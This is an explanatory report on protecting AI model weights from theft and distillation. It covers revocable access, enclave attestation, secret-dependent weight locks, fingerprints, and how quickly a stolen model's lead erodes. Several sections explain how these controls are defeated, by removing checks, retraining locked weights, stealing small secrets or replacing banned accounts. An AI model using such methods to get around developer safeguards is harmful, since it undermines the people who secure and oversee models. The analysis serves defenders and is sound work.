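The campaigns averaged about 670 requests per account. If Anthropic had closed every account after 100 requests, the same campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts. That would have raised their cost, but not necessarily stopped them. Resellers that give Chinese companies access to Claude run large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

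Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax still valued access after collecting millions of answers. Like revoking a Blu-ray player, a ban cannot take back what a distiller already has, but it can block access to the next release.

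In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of covertly distilling an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3, according to OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026). American officials called this "stealing", but Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that outsiders don't know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work. That uncertainty doesn't arise when a thief copies weights, because the copy has all of the original model's abilities from the start.

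Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights. If the accusation is correct, some of what it learned from Claude is now in files anyone can download, and neither Moonshot nor Anthropic can withdraw them. The government can still act against the company. Trump officials have threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), and Transformer expects that blacklisting Moonshot would discourage American businesses from using its model. Sanctions would reduce Moonshot's income, but anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K3 could still run it.

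OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could also help counter distillation. Developers can look for repetitive requests and close the accounts behind them. This doesn't work if the distiller buys conversations that other people have had with the model, because he needs no account of his own and the customers who sold him the conversations may have used the model in an ordinary way. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this method as harder to stop than direct requests.

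## Weights that run only with permission

A thief can run a stolen model without any check like the one a browser makes on a bank's certificate. A developer could try to build in such a check before the model is stolen. In the simplest version, the program that runs the model first requests permission from the developer's server, and the developer can withdraw permission by setting the server to deny requests.

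This check takes one short message per use and is enough for a customer who keeps to the licence. It fails against a thief with readable weights because it is in the program, not the weights. The thief can delete the check or run the weights with ordinary inference code that lacks it. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar check, with a signed permission in place of the server's reply, as its example of a lock that anyone can remove.

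### Releasing the key to an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that can prove what code it runs and keep data from the machine's owner. A developer can store its weights only in encrypted form and give the decryption key only to enclaves that run an approved program. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes how an enclave proves what it is running, which engineers call remote attestation. Cheng and colleagues apply the method to AI models. A key release could go like this:

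1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file on a server.
2. The server's processor loads the inference program into an enclave and computes a hash of it.
3. The program makes a new key pair inside the enclave. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the new public key, using a signing key tied to the chip.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature with the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
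5. If both are correct, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and starts answering questions.

A thief who controls the rest of the server can copy the encrypted file and the message in step 5, but he can't decrypt either. Encryption in storage alone would not stop him from changing the program to save the decrypted weights to disk, but here that change alters the program's hash, so the key server won't send it the key.

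The key server is a verifier, so the developer now has something to revoke. How much this helps depends on what the thief already has.

| What the thief has | Effect of refusing the key |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | He can't run the model |
| Encrypted weights and control of a server with a running enclave | He can question the model until the enclave needs the key again |
| Encrypted weights and the decryption key | None |
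| Decrypted weights | None |

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that enclaves protect the place where a model runs, but not a working copy that has left it.

The developer can shorten the exposure in the second case by having the program erase the weights and request the key again every hour. The model then depends on the key server, just as short-lived certificates depend on the service that renews them, and it stops everywhere if the server is down for more than an hour. The developer also has to guard the list of approved hashes as carefully as the key, because an employee who could add to the list could get the key for his own program.

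Cheng and colleagues rate the extra computing as moderate. They considered enclaves unsuitable for large models because, at the time, enclaves were commercially available only on ordinary processors, not AI chips. That objection is now weaker because Google places models such as Gemini in enclaves on its own AI chips, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Revoking a processor

Attestation depends on the signing key in the chip. A thief who extracted that key could sign a false report that the approved program was running in an enclave, and the key server would send him the decryption key.

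If one chip's key is stolen, the chip's maker can revoke its certificate, as a certificate authority would. According to Imamura, the party that checks a report uses certificates and revocation lists that usually come from the hardware's maker. If a flaw affects a whole version of a processor, the maker or the developer has to reject every chip of that version, and honest operators can't start the model on those chips until they repair or replace them. The checking party can also reject reports that list software with known serious flaws.

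The developer owns the key server and can set it to withhold the decryption key whenever it can't get a current revocation list, rather than soft-fail like a browser. But revoking a chip does not recover a key that the server sent before anyone knew about the chip's flaw.

Imamura excludes physical attacks on the chip from the protocol's analysis, but notes that some are cheap enough to affect where to keep the machines. A commenter on *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post that reviews ways to lock models, wrote that enclaves are "only decently secure" and that nobody should count on them against a foreign state.

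### Networks that need a secret

Researchers have also tried to build access control into the weights. Anyone can run such a model without decrypting it, but it gives poor answers unless the user supplies a secret.

In a small example, a model multiplies its input by two stored weights, 5 and −2, and adds the results. Authorised users have a secret instruction to reverse the sign of the second result before adding. For an input of 2, they get 10 + 4 = 14, while a thief without the secret gets 10 − 4 = 6. One of the designs in *Preventing AI Misuse*, from 2020, uses a secret to reverse signs in this way for many of the model's intermediate results. In tests on small image classifiers, using the wrong secret cut accuracy by 70 to 80 percent.

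Another design from 2020 divides each picture into small blocks and shuffles the pixels in each block according to a secret rule. The model trains only on shuffled pictures, so a user has to shuffle new ones the same way. The weights need no decryption, but the developer has to retrain the model to change the rule.

Wang and colleagues instead remove a small share of the weights, choosing the largest because they have the most influence, and use the missing values as the secret. They explain the effect by the number of layers, or rounds of calculation, in the model. Setting the largest 5 percent of a layer's weights to zero removes at least 5 percent of the sum of their squares. This lowers an upper limit on how much the model's output can vary to at most 0.95 of its previous value, and the reduction multiplies from layer to layer. After 50 layers the limit is at most

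0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

of what it was. A model whose output barely changes with its input can only guess. *LoREnc* (2026) also withholds part of the weights and supplies the missing part from a secure environment when an authorised user runs the model. Its tests were mainly on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) lock only some of a model's abilities. The secret is a list of paired positions, and the user must swap the weights in each pair to unlock those abilities. The swaps affect about 5 percent of the model. The researchers train the model to work in both arrangements, then teach the rearranged version something extra while penalising changes in the public version. Training both versions every step would double the computation, but training the rearranged one every twentieth step adds only about 5 percent.

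| Secret | Model tested | Test | With the secret | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, blocks of 4 × 4 | Small image classifier | Ten kinds of object | 94.3% | 27.1% |
| Missing weights | Image classifiers | 100 kinds of object | About the same as an unlocked model | 1.02% |
| Swapped weights | Language model, 180 million weights | 400 invented biographies | 100% | 0% |
| Swapped weights | Language model, 650 million weights | Share of comparisons won at following instructions | Over 85% | About 15% |

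Random guessing would score 10 percent in the first test and 1 percent in the second, so the thief got a poor classifier from the model with the pixel lock and an almost useless one from the model with missing weights. A thief who steals El Feghali and colleagues' model can still use all of its public abilities.

These locks stop anyone who never had the secret from using the model, but the developer can't withdraw the secret from someone who has it. A user who has restored the missing weights, or swapped the listed ones, can save the result as an ordinary model. The secret is also easy to steal because it is small. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that their secret would take up about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion weights. Over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, a thief could copy it in about a quarter of a second, whereas copying the full set of weights would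 take days.

The developer can store the secret in hardware to keep it from a thief who controls a server. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reorders some of the numbers inside the model and adds a small circuit to the AI chip. The circuit uses a stored secret to put the numbers back in order. The paper reports less than 0.1 percent extra computation for a 7,168-bit secret. In *Authority Backdoor* (2025), the hardware adds a mark to each input, and the model has learned to give wrong answers when the mark is missing.

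The thief then has to steal a suitable chip as well as the weights. But if the chip already stores the secret, someone who has both can keep running the model indefinitely without the developer's permission. The developer would have to get the hardware back to stop them.

### Retraining a locked model

A thief who has the locked weights can also change them. In the small example, training on a few correct answers would move the −2 towards 2, and the model would no longer need the secret. *Preventing AI Misuse* reports that retraining on a small fraction of the original training data easily restored the accuracy of the 2020 sign-reversing design. For the pixel-shuffling design, retraining on 2 percent of the data raised a thief's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

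Language models have had the same problem. Some researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user's question contained a password. El Feghali and colleagues report that a team testing this in 2024 recovered the hidden abilities with a few demonstrations.

Even the owner's retraining can break a lock. Wang and colleagues found that models with earlier locks reached up to 87 percent accuracy without the secret after the owner updated them for a new task. Their method keeps every update inside the missing weights, so the owner can improve the model without unlocking the rest.

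El Feghali and colleagues tested their lock against retraining with the 400 invented biographies, all of which the locked version had memorised. An attacker without the secret trained the public version on 200 of them, making 100 passes through the data, and then asked it about the other 200. It answered no questions correctly, just like a model that had never seen any of the biographies.

This is good evidence that the public version doesn't leak memorised facts. It is a weaker test for skills, because a thief can teach a model Spanish from any Spanish text but can't work out an invented person's salary from other people's. If the locked ability is a skill, the lock protects the developer only to the extent that training the skill again costs the thief more than stealing it.

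The same researchers also tested what an attacker could do with part of the secret. The model's accuracy stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90 percent of the swaps. But the researchers offer no mathematical proof of security. After training, they could partly identify the weights involved in the swaps from their sizes, though they could not tell how to rearrange them. They expect that an attacker with more computing power might find better methods.

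A related kind of lock increases the computing resources needed to retrain a model. During training, a computer must store many intermediate results that it can discard when the model is only answering questions. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses this difference by replacing parts of a model with deeper versions that give nearly the same answers but take more resources to retrain. The thief can still run the model without retraining it.

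Results on small models may not hold for large ones. At two bytes each, a terabyte holds about 500 billion weights, roughly 770 times as many as El Feghali and colleagues' larger model has. Large models also tolerate damage well. Li and colleagues cite a finding that removing a quarter of the layers from a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights made it only slightly worse. A lock that scrambles randomly chosen weights could therefore ruin a small classifier but hardly affect a chatbot, so Li and colleagues designed theirs to find the few numbers that matter most.

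### Permission for every question

The proposal that comes closest to real revocation is Cheng and colleagues' OML, short for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download the model, but the user's computer would have to send the owner a hash of each question and get back a signed permission that works only for that question. Without that permission, the model would give a poor answer. The owner could cut off a thief at the next question by refusing to sign.

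It is hard to build the check into the model so that nobody can remove it. The researchers prove that this would be possible with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it works as before but hides which of several equivalent programs it was made from. Current versions are far too slow for large models. Ordinary scrambling is fast, but the researchers expect that a determined team would eventually undo it.

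Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, avoids this problem. In a toy version that would be easy to break, the owner encrypts the weights 3 and 4 by multiplying them by a secret 7, and publishes 21 and 28. A user with the inputs 2 and 1 computes

21 × 2 + 28 × 1 = 70

and sends the result to the owner, who divides it by 7 and returns 10, the answer that the original weights would have given. A thief with the published weights can compute 70 but needs the owner to turn it into 10. In a real system, the owner could refuse to decrypt his next answer, however many copies of the weights he had.

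The obstacle is speed. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this kind of encryption often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, so an answer that now takes two seconds would take between 33 minutes and more than two days. The encryption also wouldn't protect any unencrypted original weights the developer kept, which a thief could steal and run normally.

Even a perfect lock would reveal something through the answers it allowed, as distillation does. The researchers show that a student model that could in principle match the original needs at most about

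*N* = *C* · (*d* + log(1/*δ*)) / *ε*²

answers to random questions to copy it with an average squared error of *ε* or less. Here *d* measures how complex the student can be, *δ* is the chance of failure and *C* is a constant. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many answers. The owner therefore has to limit how many permissions it gives out.

### Fingerprints

*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) finds research on locks much less developed than research on proving ownership after a theft. In one method of proving ownership, called fingerprinting, the owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious online service gives the same answer, it is probably running the owner's model. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) describes how to add similar identifying marks to image models by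 editing their weights directly.

Cheng and colleagues use fingerprints in OML 1.0, the version they consider ready for use. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, deposits money and agrees to get permission for every question. Inspectors posing as customers ask the secret questions. If the company gives a fingerprint answer without having asked for permission, it loses some of its deposit.

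Suppose the company skips permission for one question in a hundred. Each inspection then has a 99 percent chance of missing the violation. After 1,024 independent inspections, the chance that it has escaped every time is

0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.00003,

or about one in 30,000. The researchers put 1,024 fingerprints into Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, with little loss of accuracy. This is more than ten times the size of the largest language model in the table above, but the test was of detecting use, not of preventing it.

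The calculation assumes that every fingerprint works, but some don't. In models with up to about 2,000 fingerprints, at least half of the fingerprints survived ordinary retraining. Extra instructions that the host adds to each question can also suppress the unusual answers. The owner can use each fingerprint only once, because asking the question reveals it.

An owner can use fingerprints to persuade a court or a cloud company to act against a public service that uses a stolen model. But the owner has to be able to query the model first. A thief who runs it privately doesn't let anyone do that, and he has also paid no deposit.

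## Whether faster model releases devalue a stolen model

A thief who runs a stolen model in private can keep it indefinitely, but other developers will go on releasing better ones. If they do so quickly enough, the copy might lose its value without anyone finding or disabling it. Whether that happens depends on what the thief wants the model for.

A company that steals a competitor's model to offer a rival service cares how far the copy is behind the competitor's newest model. A thief who could have downloaded a free model gains only the stolen model's lead over the best open-weight one. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network cares whether the model can do it, which doesn't depend on what other models exist.

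| Measure of the stolen model's worth | When the victim releases a better model | When someone releases a better open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance behind the victim's newest model | Increases | No change |
| Lead over open-weight models | No change | Shrinks |
| What the model can do | No change | No change |

### How long the lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a score of 130 by definition, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It had earlier estimated the pace at about 15 points a year from April 2024.

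Suppose a thief copies a leading model on the day of its release and never improves it. After *t* years, the newest models are 14*t* points ahead of his copy. If open-weight models start *G* points behind the copy and improve at the same pace, its lead over them is

*G* − 14*t*,

which reaches zero after *G*/14 years.

Epoch AI's figures support two estimates of *G*. In May 2026, Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is about 5 points, and the thief would lose his lead in four months. Epoch also measured the gap in points directly and got an average of 8, with a likely range of 7 to 11. Open models need about seven months to gain 8 points at the same rate.

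The four-month figure is lower because Epoch used a lenient standard. It recalculated the scores many times from random selections of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months, which fits the 8-point gap much better. The table uses the 8-point gap for a stolen model with a score of 160.

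| Time since the theft | Stolen model's score | Distance behind the newest model | Lead over open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 months | 160 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 160 | 7 | 1 |
| 12 months | 160 | 14 | −6 |

A government that steals a model may already have access to its own companies' private models, so the best open-weight models are not always the right comparison. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. At the recent pace of progress, a seven-month lag is again about 8 points.

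### Models that open developers have caught up with

Progress is less steady in practice than in the formula. Epoch's September data show when an open-weight model matched the score of each of these closed models.

| Closed model and release date | Score | Open-weight model with at least that score | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
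| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September 2026 | More than 5 months |

Most of these periods are longer than Epoch's average lag, even on its strict test, because Epoch measures something slightly different. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, was better than o3 but not GPT-5. Epoch measures its lag from the release of GPT-5, when closed models overtook Kimi K2.5's level, which gives less than six months. A thief who had stolen o3 on its release day would have been ahead of every open model for nine months, from that day until the release of Kimi K2.5.

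A single open release can also overtake several closed models at once. In early July 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was more than 10 points ahead of the best open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut that gap to about 5 points and overtook Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. Moonshot was not due to publish K3's weights until the end of July, so a thief with either of those two models would have had perhaps two more weeks before the weights of a stronger one were public.

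Epoch scores the largest leaked version of LLaMA at 109.7 and the largest version of Llama 2 at 113.6. If these scores are right, anyone using the leaked files could get a better model from Meta itself less than five months after the leak. However, the scores of such old models are uncertain, and the ranges for these two overlap.

### Theft before release

A thief who steals a finished model before its release has it for longer, and open-weight models are further behind it when he starts. If the model would lead open-weight models by 8 points at release, it leads by 11.5 points when stolen three months early and stays ahead for about ten months after the theft.

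For example, Epoch's data date the publication of o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. A thief who stole o3 in December would have been ahead of open-weight models for 13 months instead of nine, if the copy had been as good as the version OpenAI released. The December version may have been weaker, because developers often keep training a model until they release it.

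Epoch also notes that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Withholding a dangerous model keeps it from customers who might misuse it, but makes its weights more valuable to steal. The developer therefore has to guard those weights at least as well as its public models' weights, and for longer.

### The lag in cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the lag only for cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

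In one set of tests, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The other tests used simulated company networks, where a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

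AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the security staff and alarms of a well-defended company. AISI also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked the skill to attack the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan.

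The lag may not keep shrinking. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of cyber ability. A thief with a leading model could therefore expect about a half-year lead over open-weight users in cyberattacks.

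A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable if the closed models have improved a lot in that time. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, and the best closed model scored 60.

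### What one score leaves out

Epoch's scale is arbitrary, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, which republishes the index as a chart. Globaia adds that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new models and tests. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch's data in May and 161.7 in September, although the model had not changed. That 2.3-point shift equals two months of progress, so no estimate of a stolen model's lead can be accurate to the week.

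The index probably also makes open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch says open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because open-model developers work harder to improve results on public tests. A stolen model may therefore still do better work than an open model that has matched it in the index.

More importantly, an average score can hide the one ability that made the model worth stealing. Suppose a stolen model scores 90 on a test of writing software and 80 on a test of designing dangerous viruses, while a new open-weight model scores 100 and 70. Both average 85, but the stolen model is still 10 points ahead at designing viruses, perhaps because the open model's developer removed dangerous material from its training data.

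### If everyone slows down

An open-weight developer that has to gain 8 points needs about seven months at 14 points a year. If every developer progressed at half that pace, this one would need nearly 14 months, and the stolen model would fall behind the victim's newest model half as fast. So if newer releases reduce the value of a stolen copy, slower progress would help it keep its value for longer.

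This assumes that the slowdown doesn't change the gap in points. If open-weight developers stay a fixed time behind because they need that long to learn and repeat what others have done, the gap would gradually shrink to about 4 points. A model stolen several years into the slowdown would then lose its lead in seven months, as before. Doubling the time gives a better estimate for a model stolen just before the slowdown begins.

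The effect also depends on which developers slow down. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that US Congress members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the Frontier Act. The bill would let the government suspend the development or deployment of AI models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension would not stop Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models.

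| Who works at half pace | Distance behind the victim's newest model after a year | Time until open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 points | 7 months |
| Closed developers only | 7 points | 7 months |
| Everyone | 7 points | 14 months |

If only closed developers slow down, a stolen model stays useful for longer to a competitor who took it to sell, but not to someone who wanted a model better than the free ones. Short pauses make little difference. If every developer stopped for two weeks, each would end up about half a point behind where it would have been, and the thief would keep his lead for two more weeks.

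Stolen weights keep their value longer if AI development slows, but this is a weak argument against slowing down. A slowdown also delays the models that would be most dangerous if stolen, and it gives developers more time to secure their weights before those models exist.

### A thief who improves the model

All these calculations assume that the stolen model stays as it was. A thief with readable weights can also train it further, as hobbyists did with LLaMA and Miqu. If he raises its score by *h* points a year, its lead over open-weight models becomes

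*G* − (14 − *h*)*t*.

If a thief starts with an 8-point lead and gains 7 points a year (*h* = 7), the lead lasts nearly 14 months, the same as if everyone else had slowed to half pace. A thief who could gain 14 points a year would never lose the lead.

Some developers have made gains like this quickly. DeepSeek trained the base version of its V3 model to reason step by step and released the result as R1 in January 2025, less than four weeks after V3. Epoch gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1 139.7. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.1 eight weeks later, and the score rose from 146.2 to 150.9. The best closed models gain about 2 points in eight weeks, so a thief who managed one improvement the size of GLM-5.1's would keep his lead for about four months longer.

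The thief might not manage it. DeepSeek got its large gain when training models to reason was new, and the leading models of 2026 have already had that training. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, eight weeks after Kimi K2.6, and it scored half a point lower. All these companies had the data, software and staff that produced the original, whereas a thief with only the weight files would have to supply his own. A small criminal group could probably adapt a stolen model to its own purposes, but would find it hard to improve the model's general ability. A foreign AI company would have a much better chance.

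Even without further training, a thief can get more from the same weights by spending more on running them. The Decoder describes tests in which Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure the length of cyberattack task a model could handle, based on the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and of 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. The task length that leading models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the fivefold increase in tokens gave about the same improvement as ten months of new models at that rate. A thief may therefore be able to do more with a stolen model over the years, as computing becomes cheaper.

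The thief could also use the model to help develop its successor, but this would take even more computing, which limits who could do it. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000. It also reports that OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective computing as DeepSeek has in total just to run an automated research assistant. A developer in DeepSeek's position would gain a great deal from stolen weights, since it would not have to train the model itself. But it would have far less computing than the victim to run the model for research, so it would probably not overtake the victim this way.

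### New keys and new models

Unlike a completed key rotation, which makes the old key fail, releasing a better model leaves the old model working. The two can look alike because in both cases the owner moves on and the thief is left with something old.

Retiring the old model does not help either, because it cuts off only lawful customers. AISI says one advantage of open-weight models is that businesses can rely on them without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw them, and thieves who hold stolen weights have the same advantage.

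The labels companies put on old models can be misleading here. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* marks that model, released in September 2026, as deprecated and recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis still tests the older model every 18 hours, so "deprecated" means only that customers now have a better option.

Releasing models faster also does not remove the thief from the developer's systems. If he can still get in, he can copy each new model as soon as it is finished, just as a thief who stays on a bank's server can copy each new key. His best copy then never falls further behind the developer's newest model. The developer has to find out how he got in before a new release can make his copy outdated.

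### Old models that stay dangerous

When models improve quickly, it is reasonable to worry less about the commercial harm from theft. Few customers would pay for a stolen model when a better one is free, and the thief has to pay for the computing power to run it. Research from 2025 listed by Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match leading models within a year, so after that the lawful model also runs on cheaper hardware.

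The argument is much weaker when the concern is what the model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model for cyberattacks in July 2026, and Astra had replaced it by September. In tests without the usual safeguards, Astra scored 100 percent at turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reports that Sol had scored 78.5 percent. Anyone who had stolen Sol could still use it to write most of those attacks after Astra replaced it.

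Open-weight releases can reduce the danger a stolen model adds, but only by making the same dangerous abilities available to everyone. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A thief who had stolen a closed model with that ability in the spring would have had it about half a year before everyone else. Since then, the stolen copy would have added little to the danger, because any attacker can download GLM-5.3.

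Open-weight models may also not catch up with a stolen model in every ability. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. If open-weight developers followed this advice for biological weapons, for example, a thief's lead in that field could last for many years, even as his copy fell far behind in everything else.

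How long such an ability stays dangerous depends on the target. An attack on a flaw in Firefox fails once users have installed the fix, although the same critic points out that hospitals, unlike criminals, cannot change their methods within a week. A method for making a poison or a virus keeps working regardless of new releases, so releasing a better model does not make a stolen model that can supply such a method any less dangerous.

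## Limiting what a stolen model can do

Fixing a flaw in Firefox doesn't change the thief's copy of the model, but it makes the copy less useful to him because the software he is targeting has changed. After a theft, a developer can help others fix the targets. Governments can make it harder for the thief to get the computers he needs, and courts can act against him if they can reach him.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

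The US National Security Agency (NSA) had to rely on repairs after it lost some of its hacking programs. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them. One of the programs, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An attacker who could send messages to the file-sharing service could take over the computer without its user clicking on anything.

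The NSA could not recall EternalBlue, but it reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the program. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

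EternalBlue did not work on computers with the fix. But many owners of newer Windows computers had not installed it, and most Windows XP users couldn't get it, because Microsoft had stopped supporting that version in 2014. Microsoft released a free fix for XP only after the worm had started to spread. A patch, like a revocation notice, protects only the computers it reaches.

### What FireEye published

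In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that government-backed attackers had stolen the programs it used to test its customers' defences. The same day, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that help security software recognise the stolen programs. It also listed 16 flaws that customers should fix first. Fixes already existed, because the stolen programs exploited only flaws that software makers already knew about.

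FireEye could write these rules because it knew what each program did. A model, however, can write a different program for each target, so a rule that detects one may miss the next.

However, the developer still has the original model and can ask it the questions a thief would ask. If a thief might use the model to find flaws in hospital software, the developer can search the same software first and report the flaws to the software's makers. The developer could also publish the stolen version's test results, so that companies know what kinds of attack to expect. But most of the useful information would have to go privately to the people who can fix the flaws, because publishing flaws before they are fixed would help every other attacker too.

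### Early access for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have started this work without a known theft, by letting defenders use powerful models before other customers. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

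Anthropic also searched for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. One flaw was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an attack that would have let someone forge a certificate and run a convincing copy of a bank's website, without stealing a key from the bank or a certificate authority. The project has fixed the flaw, but each device still needs the new version.

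Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records Anthropic's public count for open-source projects in May. Anthropic (2026) gives the November count, which covers flaws of every severity found by any Claude model.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
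| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. The count of fixes is incomplete because maintainers don't always announce them. The count of reports includes 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, some of which may be mistaken. Even so, the list of possible flaws waiting for a fix roughly tripled.

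Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, and many of those who do this work are volunteers. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. After a theft, Anthropic would have good reason to send them faster. Software companies usually allow about 90 days before publishing a flaw, on the assumption that few attackers know about it. A thief with the same model could find the flaw at any time during those 90 days.

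Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Defenders use the model to find 80 percent of them, and the maintainers fix 40. If the thief's copy finds flaws at the same rate but independently of the defenders' search, it will find about 48 of the remaining 60. If it finds the same 80 the defenders found, the thief can still exploit the 40 that weren't fixed. He may need only one, so finding flaws first helps little unless maintainers fix nearly all of them and users install the fixes.

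Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises the programme because almost none of the flaws had been patched and Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's page now gives details of flaws whose waiting period has ended. For the others, it publishes a hash of each finding so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed it. Schneier on Security also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If so, stealing Mythos Preview would give an attacker less of an advantage in finding flaws, but defenders would also gain less from early access.

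### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI gives approved defenders access through a programme called Daybreak. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, said that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to these abilities first, then members of Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for general defensive work. Astra had already found two unknown flaws during OpenAI's tests, which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers. The announcement gave no results from outside defenders.

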